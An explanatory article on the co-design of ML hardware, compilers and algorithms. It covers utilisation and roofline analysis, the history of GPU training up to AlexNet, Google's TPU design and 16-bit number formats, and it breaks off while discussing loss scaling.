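# Co-design of hardware, compilers and algorithms in machine learning: efficiency gains and the hardware lottery

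## What co-design means and why chips rarely reach their peak speed

Co-design in machine learning means choosing the hardware, the software that drives it and the algorithm it runs so that they suit one another. A company may design a chip and its compiler together, or a researcher may rewrite an algorithm to suit a chip already on sale. Both approaches have made machine learning cheaper, because a chip running a badly fitted program can stand idle most of the time. They also raise the possibility that a method wins because it suits the available machines and not because it is better. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery.

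### From chip to model

Most machine learning runs on accelerators, chips specialised for its arithmetic. The two best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations in parallel, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list or a table. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers, and circuits for this take up much of an accelerator's area.

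The numbers a chip computes with are stored at several levels of memory. Registers, right beside the arithmetic circuits, hold a few. A larger on-chip memory holds some more, and most of the model sits in separate memory chips, which have more room but take more time and energy to reach. Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning*, put the energy of one access to off-chip memory at roughly 200 times that of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. They put an access to on-chip memory at about ten times.

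A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. Its programmer decides how to cut the matrices into tiles that fit on the chip and in what order to load them. The compiler, one level above the kernels, translates a model's graph of operations into programs for the chip and can merge neighbouring operations to keep intermediate results out of off-chip memory. While the program runs, the runtime software starts kernels on the chips, reserves memory and moves data between machines. The model is the top layer, a network of operations whose numerical weights training adjusts.

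### Running time and utilisation

Manufacturers state a chip's peak speed in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Programs seldom get there. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves, and it gives a simple formula:

running time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

An algorithm that needs half the operations takes one and a half times as long if it also lowers utilisation from 60 to 20 per cent. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel report in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code* that straightforward code for algorithms with the fewest operations often falls short of the best performance by a factor of ten or more.

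The effect of utilisation is easiest to see when the operations are held fixed. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) sped up a program that multiplies two large matrices on one multicore Intel machine by changing only the software. Rewriting it from Python into C made it 47 times as fast. Running its loops on many processor cores raised the factor to 366. Reorganising the program to reuse data still in fast memory raised it to 6,727, and using vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, raised it to 62,806.

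*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), prepared for an MIT course by one of the paper's co-authors, breaks the exercise into finer steps. The matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. The figures differ somewhat from the published ones because they come from the course's own run.

| Version | Seconds | Speed-up over Python | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | under 0.001% |
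| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over the cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Matrices split recursively into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
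| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

Each version does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Reordering three nested loops makes the program 6.5 times faster without changing the result, because it then reads the numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The last row shows that calling Intel's library from the start would have given nearly the whole gain at once, and the standard machine learning frameworks do call such libraries. The factor of 50,000 therefore measures how much speed a programmer loses by ignoring the hardware altogether, not how much faster a modern training run could be.

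Tuning also goes out of date as hardware changes. Schardl moved the recursive version to a newer machine with 48 cores and a peak speed more than five times as high. It ran in 1.09 seconds, compared with 1.30 on the old machine, but its share of the peak fell from 12.6 to 2.7 per cent. Raising that share required a new inner loop, written for the newer chip's wider vectors, that keeps a block of 8 by 24 results in 24 of the 32 vector registers while it works on them. This version took 0.052 seconds and reached 58 per cent of the peak.

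A version meant to improve on that loop loaded a whole vector of numbers at a time and rearranged them inside the registers. It executed slightly fewer instructions and made about half as many loads from the nearest memory, but it was slower, taking 0.063 seconds. On that chip, a single port, one of the entry points to the arithmetic circuits, handles every rearrangement and also multiplications. Which version is faster depends on the chip. Later Intel processors can send some rearrangements through a second port, so Schardl thought the new version might be faster on the next generation.

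### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Crowded ports are one cause of low utilisation. The commoner one is waiting for data. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned it into an upper limit on speed (their own term is operational intensity):

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

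Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. On a graph, the speed limit rises with intensity and then levels off, which gives the roofline model its name. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed them up, while those under the flat part are compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth.

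Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, can perform at most about 2,300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers about 7.4 trillion bytes per second. Its ridge point, the ratio of the two, is about 310 operations per byte.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 6n² bytes in total. The intensity, or number of operations per byte, is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3, so it grows with the size of the matrices. Adding two arrays takes one operation for every six bytes, an intensity of 1/6 regardless of their length. Generating text for a single user also has a low intensity. Ding and Shang (2026) note in *Learning to Formulate* that a language model producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time reads each weight once per token and does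 about one operation per byte.

| Operation on Ironwood, 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two arrays | 1/6 | 1.2 | 0.05% |
| Generating text for one user | about 1 | 7.4 | 0.3% |
| Multiplying 256-by-256 matrices | 85 | 630 | 27% |
| Multiplying 4,096-by-4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 2,300 | 100% |

The large multiplication takes at least 60 microseconds. Adding two matrices of the same size takes 14, about a quarter as long, though it involves only 1/8,192 as much arithmetic. This is also why companies that serve language models process many users' requests together. The chip then reads the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic intensity rises with the number of users.

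These figures are upper limits that assume a good kernel. The figure of n/3 operations per byte holds only if each matrix crosses the memory boundary once. A kernel that computes the result in square tiles T numbers wide, and fetches the input strips again for every tile, gets about T/2 operations per byte. To reach the ridge point on Ironwood, it would need tiles more than 600 numbers wide and enough on-chip memory to hold them. The rule also assumes that the chip computes and fetches at the same time. If a kernel waits for each load to finish before it computes, the two times add up, and the large multiplication takes 74 microseconds instead of 60.

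The roofline shows how an algorithm with fewer operations can take longer. Strassen's algorithm of 1969 computes a matrix product from seven half-size products instead of the usual eight, but adds 18 additions of half-size matrices. For matrices n = 4,096 numbers wide, one round of it cuts the operations from 137 to 120 billion. On Ironwood the seven products take 52 microseconds at peak speed. If each addition reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back separately, it takes 3.4 microseconds, and all 18 take 61. The total is about 113 microseconds, against 60 for the ordinary method. A kernel that merges the additions into the multiplications would narrow the gap. Without such merging, Strassen's method matches the ordinary method's speed only when n is about 108 times the ridge point, or about 34,000 on Ironwood.

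That threshold depends on the chip, and arithmetic speed has tended to grow faster than memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues compared two successive AMD processors that used the same socket and so had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. For a program with an intensity of 1, the newer chip was hardly an improvement. At a ridge point of 4.4, the same calculation for Strassen's method would give a break-even near n = 475.

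### Strict and loose co-design

If the best algorithm depends on the chip, the two choices belong in one problem. Ding and Shang write it as a minimum inside a minimum. Let h be the chip, s the software, L(s, h) the latency (the time the task takes) and A(h) the area of the chip:

minimise over chips h with A(h) ≤ A_max: [ minimise over software s that can run on h: L(s, h) ]

The inner minimum is ordinary software tuning for a fixed chip. The outer one varies the chip and retunes the software for each version. Strictly, co-design means choosing at least two layers together, as in this formula, but the term is also used loosely to include fitting one layer to another that is already fixed. The literature switches between the two senses. Vahdatpour and Zhang define co-design as developing algorithms and hardware jointly, yet their survey includes adjusting the voltage and clock speed of a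 finished chip while it runs a language model, which can save up to 30 per cent of the energy but involves no redesign.

Whether the strict kind is worth its trouble depends on how the choices interact. Suppose two chips and two algorithms give these running times:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 10 | 12 |
| Chip B | 13 | 4 |

A team's program takes 10 units of time with algorithm 1 on chip A. Its programmers try algorithm 2 on the same chip, get 12 and drop it. Its hardware engineers try chip B with algorithm 1, get 13 and drop that. Both groups have done their jobs properly, but the team stays at 10 when algorithm 2 on chip B would take 4. If the effects of the two changes simply added up, that combination would take 15 (10 + 2 + 3). The difference of 11 comes from the interaction between chip and algorithm, which neither group can observe by changing only its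 own part.

Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026) describe when hardware and software can be optimised separately in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, which takes its examples mostly from particle physics. The clearest case is what they call a block-decomposable problem, where the result depends on one score for the hardware and one for the software, and improving either score always helps, whatever the other is. Each group can then work on its own score. A wider class, sequential problems, can be solved by fixing one side first and then the other, though sometimes only in one order. For example, if the 12 in the table were an 8, algorithm 2 would be better on both chips. A team that picked the algorithm first would then reach 4 from any starting point, but a team that started from algorithm 1 and picked the chip first would choose A and end at 8.

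They also propose measuring the loss by dividing the joint optimum by the average result of a step-by-step procedure over its possible starting points. In the original table, a team that chooses the chip first ends at 10 if it started with algorithm 1 and at 4 if it started with algorithm 2. If both starts are equally likely, the average is 7 and the ratio is 4/7, or 0.57. A ratio of 1 would mean no loss.

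The running-time formula fits this scheme. The algorithm determines the number of operations and the chip determines the peak speed, but utilisation depends on both, which couples the two design problems. If utilisation were the same for every pairing of algorithm and chip, the problem would be block-decomposable, and chip designers could pursue peak speed while algorithm designers independently pursued fewer operations.

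Ding and Shang's simulation of Ventus, a GPU design, provides a real example of the stalled table. They first tuned the software for a reference chip, then tried a larger tile, 64 by 64. This tile needs 173 vector registers, and on the reference chip it ran slower than the smaller tiles. Adding registers alone seemed to waste chip area, since the existing tiles had no use for them. When register capacity, cache and the shape of the matrix circuits could all change along with the tile, the large tile became part of the best design, which was 2.93 times as fast as the reference in its worst case. Ding and Shang deliberately chose to vary these features together, so the result shows that such combinations exist but not how to find them.

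Chips restrict their software mostly through capacity limits, and exceeding one even slightly can sharply reduce performance. If a kernel's tile is slightly too big for the registers, data spills into slower memory, and if it is slightly too big for the on-chip memory, the kernel may not run at all. Enlarging a capacity usually does nothing for kernels that already fit. It helps only once someone writes a kernel that uses the extra space, and nobody has a reason to do that until the space exists.

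In a separate study on the same design, Ding and Shang simulated a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, under a fixed limit on chip area. The best software on the reference chip cut worst-case processor cycles to 93 per cent of the reference, while changing chip and software together cut them to 43 per cent. The results are partly extrapolated from shorter inputs, and the possible gain depends on how well the reference chip already suited the task.

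Loose co-design is far easier to arrange in practice, mainly because of timing. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong et al., 2026), a roadmap by AI and hardware researchers, notes that models change within months while hardware takes years. Chip designers therefore have to guess at future workloads, and algorithm designers work with chips planned for older models.

### Why specialised chips became worth building

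For decades, designing a chip for one kind of program made little sense. From 1986 to about 2002, general-purpose processors became roughly 50 per cent faster every year. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so each generation of chips could hold more of them without overheating. The power savings began to shrink around 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Towards the end of the 2010s, processors were getting only about 3 per cent faster each year.

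The slower improvement of general-purpose processors strengthened the case for specialised chips. If general-purpose processors improved by 50 per cent a year, a chip that started out ten times as fast would lose its lead in less than six years, and development might take up two or three of those. At 3 per cent a year, the lead would last nearly 80 years.

A lead of that size is possible because general-purpose processors sacrifice efficiency for flexibility. They work through long sequences of simple instructions, and fetching and interpreting one instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of the addition it may call for, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. A chip for matrix arithmetic can do many multiplications per instruction, which reduces the overhead for each one. It can also use shorter numbers, since neural networks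 tolerate low precision, and have software plan the movement of data in advance. In MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, one of Leiserson's co-authors estimates that hardware customised for a particular domain can run applications tens to hundreds of times faster.

Shrinking transistors sped up nearly every program, even if its author did nothing. Improvements in software, algorithms and chip architecture come one case at a time, and *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that they will be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

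## Graphics processors and convolutional networks up to 2012

Several groups built specialized machines for artificial intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s, while general-purpose processors were still improving rapidly. GPUs, rather than any of these machines, became the usual hardware for training neural networks. The video game market had already funded GPU development.

### The machines that did not last

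According to Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), most of these machines that went into operation favoured logic programming, in which a program derives answers from stated facts and rules. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government began in 1982 to develop parallel computers for logic programming. The project wound down in the early 1990s without a commercial successor.

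The Connection Machine fits less well. According to the Computer History Museum, Danny Hillis's design linked up to 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction, and it was used for fluid dynamics and stock trading as well as artificial intelligence. Each processor handled one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps and multiplying them by the schoolbook method took about a thousand, which is a handicap for neural networks. Later models had more powerful processors.

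Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994. Hooker attributes this to the end of its initial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), one of Hooker's own sources, rejects the story of a great company ruined by funding cuts and blames the company itself, which went through three chief executives in two years. In an interview with Web of Stories, Hillis blames lost government and foreign sales, and a rule that each US Department of Energy laboratory had to have a different kind of supercomputer. The Computer History Museum's *Thinking Machines Corporation (TMC)* records sales of only seven first-generation machines, a profit in 1989 and then growing competition from established manufacturers. These accounts explain how a supercomputer company lost its market, but they are weak evidence about whether its design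 suited neural networks.

Hooker also mistakenly lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among the machines for logic programming. Researchers in Berkeley built it from signal-processing chips to train neural networks for speech recognition.

She attributes the end of the true neural-network chips, such as an analogue one from 1991, to the cost of custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market. An older account supports her. In their 2005 conference paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard write that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually ended in disaster. They describe it as expensive, unreliable, lacking software libraries and obsolete within a few years, and add that researchers couldn't share their results with anyone who lacked the same machine. One of the three had seen or joined several such projects.

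### Neural networks disguised as graphics

Graphics cards had none of these problems. They cost $200 to $500, most PCs could take one, and faster generations that still ran the old code came out regularly. But they were awkward to program. A GPU of that time drew triangles, and a programmer could supply only a short program, a pixel shader, to compute the colour of each pixel. Steinkraus and colleagues stored their matrices as images and read the results off as colours. This made adding two matrices easy, but summing a row of products took several passes because no pixel could use its neighbour's result.

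The chip also influenced their choice of algorithm. They rejected decision trees, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour search and several other methods because these needed too much access to memory, which left neural networks. On an Nvidia card, their two-layer network trained up to 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4 processor. Intel's mathematics library made the Pentium version 2.2 times as fast, so the Nvidia card was only about 1.5 times as fast as well-tuned code. An ATI card reached a factor of 7, but its 24-bit arithmetic lost the small weight changes that training depends on, and the error rate doubled.

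*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, cites an earlier GPU network by Oh and Jung from 2004.

### Turning convolution into matrix multiplication

Those first networks connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A convolutional network, the kind that later won the image-recognition contests, instead slides small filters over an image. Filters are also called kernels, but they are unrelated to the programs of that name. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. It uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect a similar edge anywhere in the image.

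A convolution written directly as a program consists of very short nested loops that access scattered locations in memory. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft turned it into a matrix multiplication in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. *Unrolled Memory Inner Products* (2017) illustrates the method with a 14 × 14 image and a 3 × 3 filter. The filter fits in 12 × 12 = 144 positions and covers nine numbers in each. Copying the nine numbers for each position into a row gives a matrix of 144 rows and 9 columns. Multiplying this matrix by a column of the filter's nine weights produces all 144 results at once.

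The copying takes more memory, since 196 input numbers become 1,296. With a single filter it brings little benefit, because at four bytes per number the multiplication performs only about 0.45 operations per byte. But real layers have many filters, each of which adds a column to the second matrix. They also have many input channels, which lengthen the rows of the first matrix, and training processes many images together, which adds more rows. With 64 channels, 64 filters and 100 images, the matrices measure 14,400 by 576 and 576 by 64, and the intensity rises to about 29 operations per byte. Nvidia's leading cards between 2008 and 2012 had ridge points between about 7 and 16, so such a layer could in principle keep their arithmetic circuits busy.

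With a good matrix library, the rewriting also made Chellapilla's networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU, compared with 3.1 to 4.1 times on a GPU. The GPU therefore added only about a third to the gain.

A GPU can do arithmetic faster than a CPU because it devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. A CPU uses many of its transistors for caches and control circuits, which help with unpredictable programs. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes Nvidia's GTX 280 card, which had 240 small cores in 30 groups. Each group shared 16 kilobytes of fast memory. When one set of threads had to wait for data, the card switched to another with almost no delay. This works only if a program has thousands of similar, independent calculations, and memory is fast only if neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations. Matrix multiplication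 meets both conditions.

### Measured speed-ups, 2005 to 2011

Programming GPUs became much easier in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a language similar to C that let programmers use its GPUs without expressing their calculations as graphics operations. Raina and colleagues used it to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They kept all the weights in the card's memory throughout training, because moving data between the card and the main computer could take longer than the calculation. The GPU processed a million examples for a network with 45 million weights in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The speed-up fell to about tenfold when they divided the network into overlapping patches, each with its own small matrix.

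Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain, fully connected networks with unmodified backpropagation, the decades-old standard method for adjusting weights. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35 per cent of the digits in a standard test, less than any previously published method. Training it took 114.5 hours on a GPU. They measured a 40-fold speed-up over a CPU, which would therefore have needed about six months.

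The same group turned to convolutional networks the following year in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). They gave each output number its own thread instead of unrolling the convolution into a matrix, which is simpler and also produces thousands of similar calculations. One pass through a set of object photographs took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. Five passes were enough to train a network, so they could train a hundred copies and average the results. Training that many takes about 12 days on one GPU, or two years on the CPU.

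| Year | Source | Type of network | CPU program compared with | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | Two fully connected layers | Basic code | up to 3.3 |
| 2006 | Chellapilla and colleagues | Convolutional | Ordinary convolution code | 3.1–4.1 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | Deep belief | Tuned library on two cores | 12–72 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | Many fully connected layers | Standard processor | 40 |
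| 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues | Convolutional | Compiler-optimised code | 10–60 |

Part of these gains came from comparing GPUs with inefficient CPU programs. In Schardl's matrix exercise, compiler-optimised code was still more than 100 times slower than tuned code on the same machine, so a 60-fold speedup over such code doesn't measure the difference between two chips. Raina's comparison is fairer, but the GPU program ran 72 times faster on a chip whose peak speed was less than 20 times higher, so the CPU program must have reached a much smaller share of its chip's peak. This mattered little to researchers waiting for results, because no equally good CPU program existed.

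GPU-trained convolutional networks also began to win contests. According to Schmidhuber, who worked with Cireşan on this research, a set of these networks won a traffic-sign competition in 2011 and was the first system to beat human performance in a controlled contest of visual recognition.

### Sixteen thousand cores against twelve GPUs

Google instead used the machines it already had. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. The run, which became famous in 2012, used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Without labels, one unit in the network learned to respond to faces and another to cats. The face unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for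 always answering "no face".

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the face experiment on GPUs. Hooker says that they needed only "two CPU cores and four GPUs", but the paper reports three servers, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker appears to have misread the specification of a single server. The three servers were still far less hardware than the 16,000 cores of the original experiment, and the result was no worse. The best unit recognised faces with 88.2 per cent accuracy on a test weighted to match Google's.

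The Register (2013) reported that Google's equipment cost about $1 million and that the full GPU cluster of 16 servers cost $20,000. The second figure can hardly be right, because the cluster's 64 graphics cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price. A cost of $20,000 is more plausible for three servers.

One GPU was less powerful than 1,300 CPU cores. With well-written code, each GPU managed about a trillion operations per second, so the 12 together managed about 12 trillion. Spread over 16,000 cores, that is 750 million per core, and a server core of the time could do more than 10 billion. If the two runs involved similar amounts of arithmetic, Google's cores were working at less than a tenth of their peak. Google had split each copy of the network over 169 machines, which had to exchange data constantly, and several copies sent their updates to shared servers. Coates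 and colleagues connected far fewer machines, using InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers. By their estimate, copying a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while their GPUs needed milliseconds to process an image.

They also changed the network to suit the chip. In Google's design, each unit took input from a small window of the image but, unlike in a convolutional network, had its own weights. The resulting weight matrix is mostly zeros, and their first GPU program for it ran at only 300 billion operations per second. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a window, so that each block became a small, dense matrix multiplication. To keep the total number of units constant, they moved the windows further apart. The main calculation then ran at 885 billion operations per second, compared with 1,080 billion for an ordinary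 matrix multiplication on the same card.

Extra capacity alone did not improve the result. Training a network with 11 billion weights took about three days on all 16 servers, and the network's best unit for faces was slightly less accurate, at 86.5 per cent.

### AlexNet's two halves

AlexNet, the network that persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to deep learning, was trained in five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards in one computer. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009) describes how Krizhevsky had earlier spread training over several networked computers.

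Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the planned network, so the designers put half of the filters in every layer on each card. The cards could read each other's memory directly, but doing so at every layer would have taken extra time, so the designers limited connections between the cards to certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers received input only from filters on the same card. The third convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers at the end received input from both cards.

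The restriction also reduced the arithmetic, because it halved the number of weights in each filter of the three restricted layers. AlexNet performed about 0.72 billion multiplications per image in total, while a version with every connection in place would have performed 1.14 billion.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors compared the split network with a smaller one on a single card, which had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The split network's top-five error rate, the share of images whose correct label was not among its first five guesses, was 1.2 percentage points lower, and it trained slightly faster. The comparison shows that a second card helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because the larger network would probably have been more accurate anyway. An unsplit network of full size would have been the proper comparison, but it did not fit in one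 card's memory.

The division affected what the network learned. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card detected mostly edges and patterns regardless of colour, while those on the other detected mostly colours. Later designers deliberately used the same restriction, called grouped convolution, to reduce arithmetic even on a single chip.

AlexNet's contest entry, which averaged the predictions of several such networks, had a top-5 error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team.

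### Which layer adapted

Up to 2012, researchers adapted their networks and software to graphics cards designed for games. They rewrote convolutions as matrix products, grouped units into blocks and split a network in half. Because the hardware was fixed, this was co-design only in the loose sense. Software and algorithms were sometimes co-designed in the strict sense. Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU kernels alongside his network, and Coates and colleagues chose their network's connections and kernels together.

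Nvidia changed its products in these years for general computing, not for neural networks in particular. It introduced CUDA, and it gave its 400 series a cache shared by all cores, which spared programmers much of the work of managing memory by hand. Moving Cireşan's program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 was enough to make it two to three times as fast.

Nvidia released cuDNN, its library for neural networks, in 2014, two years after AlexNet. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) compared cuDNN with Facebook's own convolution programs in more than 8,000 configurations and found Facebook's significantly faster over a wide range of problem sizes. Nvidia added circuits designed specifically for neural networks to its GPUs even later.

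## Google's tensor processing unit and its compiler

Google designed its first TPU for neural networks it was already running, instead of fitting its networks to a chip already on sale.

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran almost for free on spare capacity in the company's data centres. According to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, this changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search with neural-network speech recognition for three minutes a day. It set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs at inference, which means running a network after training, and kept buying GPUs for training. Design, testing and deployment took 15 months.

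### Multiplying matrices in a systolic array

The TPU's main component is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the idea in the late 1970s.

Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To compute it, each cell in a two-by-two grid first loads one weight and keeps it. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every step, while running sums move one cell down. The top row of cells receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one step later so that each input meets the correct sum.

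| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The eight multiplications use 16 numbers, but the array reads only eight from memory and never writes an unfinished sum back. In an array 256 cells wide, each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications, which saves much of the energy that memory access would use.

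With only two rows of inputs, the cells are idle half the time. A thousand rows would take 1,002 steps and keep the cells busy for 99.8 per cent of that time, so the array suits large matrices.

Other engineers had built systolic chips for neural networks before Google did, including the one in the Synapse-1 computer of the early 1990s. Unlike the builders of those machines, who had to find buyers, Google built its chip for its own use and could measure the workload it would run.

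### Speed and energy in Google's data centres

The first TPU had 65,536 cells in a 256 by 256 grid and ran at 700 million steps per second. Its peak speed was 92 trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. The cells multiplied 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Trained networks usually still work with their weights rounded to 8-bit integers. The designers also left out caches and the circuits a CPU uses to predict what a program will do next. Control circuits took up only 2 per cent of the chip.

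Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres, using six programs that represented 95 per cent of Google's neural-network inference. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Excluding the power used by the host servers, it did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU. With the host servers included, these figures fell to 34 and 16.

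Part of the TPU's lead over the CPU came from the number format. The CPU programs used floating-point arithmetic, except for one that Google had rewritten for 8-bit integers, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's lead in work per watt would have shrunk from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The lower figure in each range is an average that ignores how often Google used each program.

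Limits on response time also favoured the TPU. For the most heavily used type of network, developers wanted 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU could process only 16 requests together, which held it to 37 per cent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU could process 200 and reached 80 per cent of its own. For a service that needs such quick answers, such as a search engine, the TPU therefore handled about 17 times as many requests per second as the GPU. Without the limit, as in a job that can run overnight, the ratio was less than 8.

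### Waiting for weights

The first TPU's memory delivered only 34 billion bytes per second. The chip's ridge point was therefore about 2,700 operations per byte, so each one-byte weight had to take part in about 1,350 multiply-adds to keep the array busy. A fully connected network uses each weight once per request, so it would have needed batches of about 1,350 requests.

| Program | Type of network | Speed (CPU = 1) | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Achieved |
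|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | Fully connected | 41.0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | Fully connected | 18.5 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | Recurrent | 3.5 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | Recurrent | 1.2 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | Convolutional | 40.3 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | Convolutional | 71.0 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The four memory-bound programs ran at 3 to 13 per cent of the chip's peak, and fully connected and recurrent networks made up 90 per cent of the TPU's work. (A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward.) CNN1 was slow partly because some of its layers were too narrow to fill the array, and partly because its four fully connected layers had to wait for weights.

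Jouppi and colleagues then simulated changes to the chip. Giving it the K80's type of memory made it 3.2 times as fast on the weighted average, after allowing for time spent communicating with the host. Raising the clock speed alone did almost nothing. A larger array of 512 by 512 cells made the chip slightly slower. For example, LSTM1 has matrices of 600 by 600, which the real array covered in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger array needed four pieces, but each took four times as long, so the total was 32 microseconds.

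### bfloat16 and loss scaling

The first TPU could not train networks in practice, because training relies on floating-point numbers. Google's second generation, announced in 2017, added support for them in a 16-bit format called bfloat16.

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its rough size, and mantissa bits that hold its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. The older 16-bit format, FP16, has fewer exponent bits than the standard 32-bit format, FP32. bfloat16 keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits and shortens only the mantissa.

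| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest number at full precision | Largest number | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |

The range matters because many gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight, are tiny. The smallest positive number FP16 can hold, even at reduced precision, is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero.

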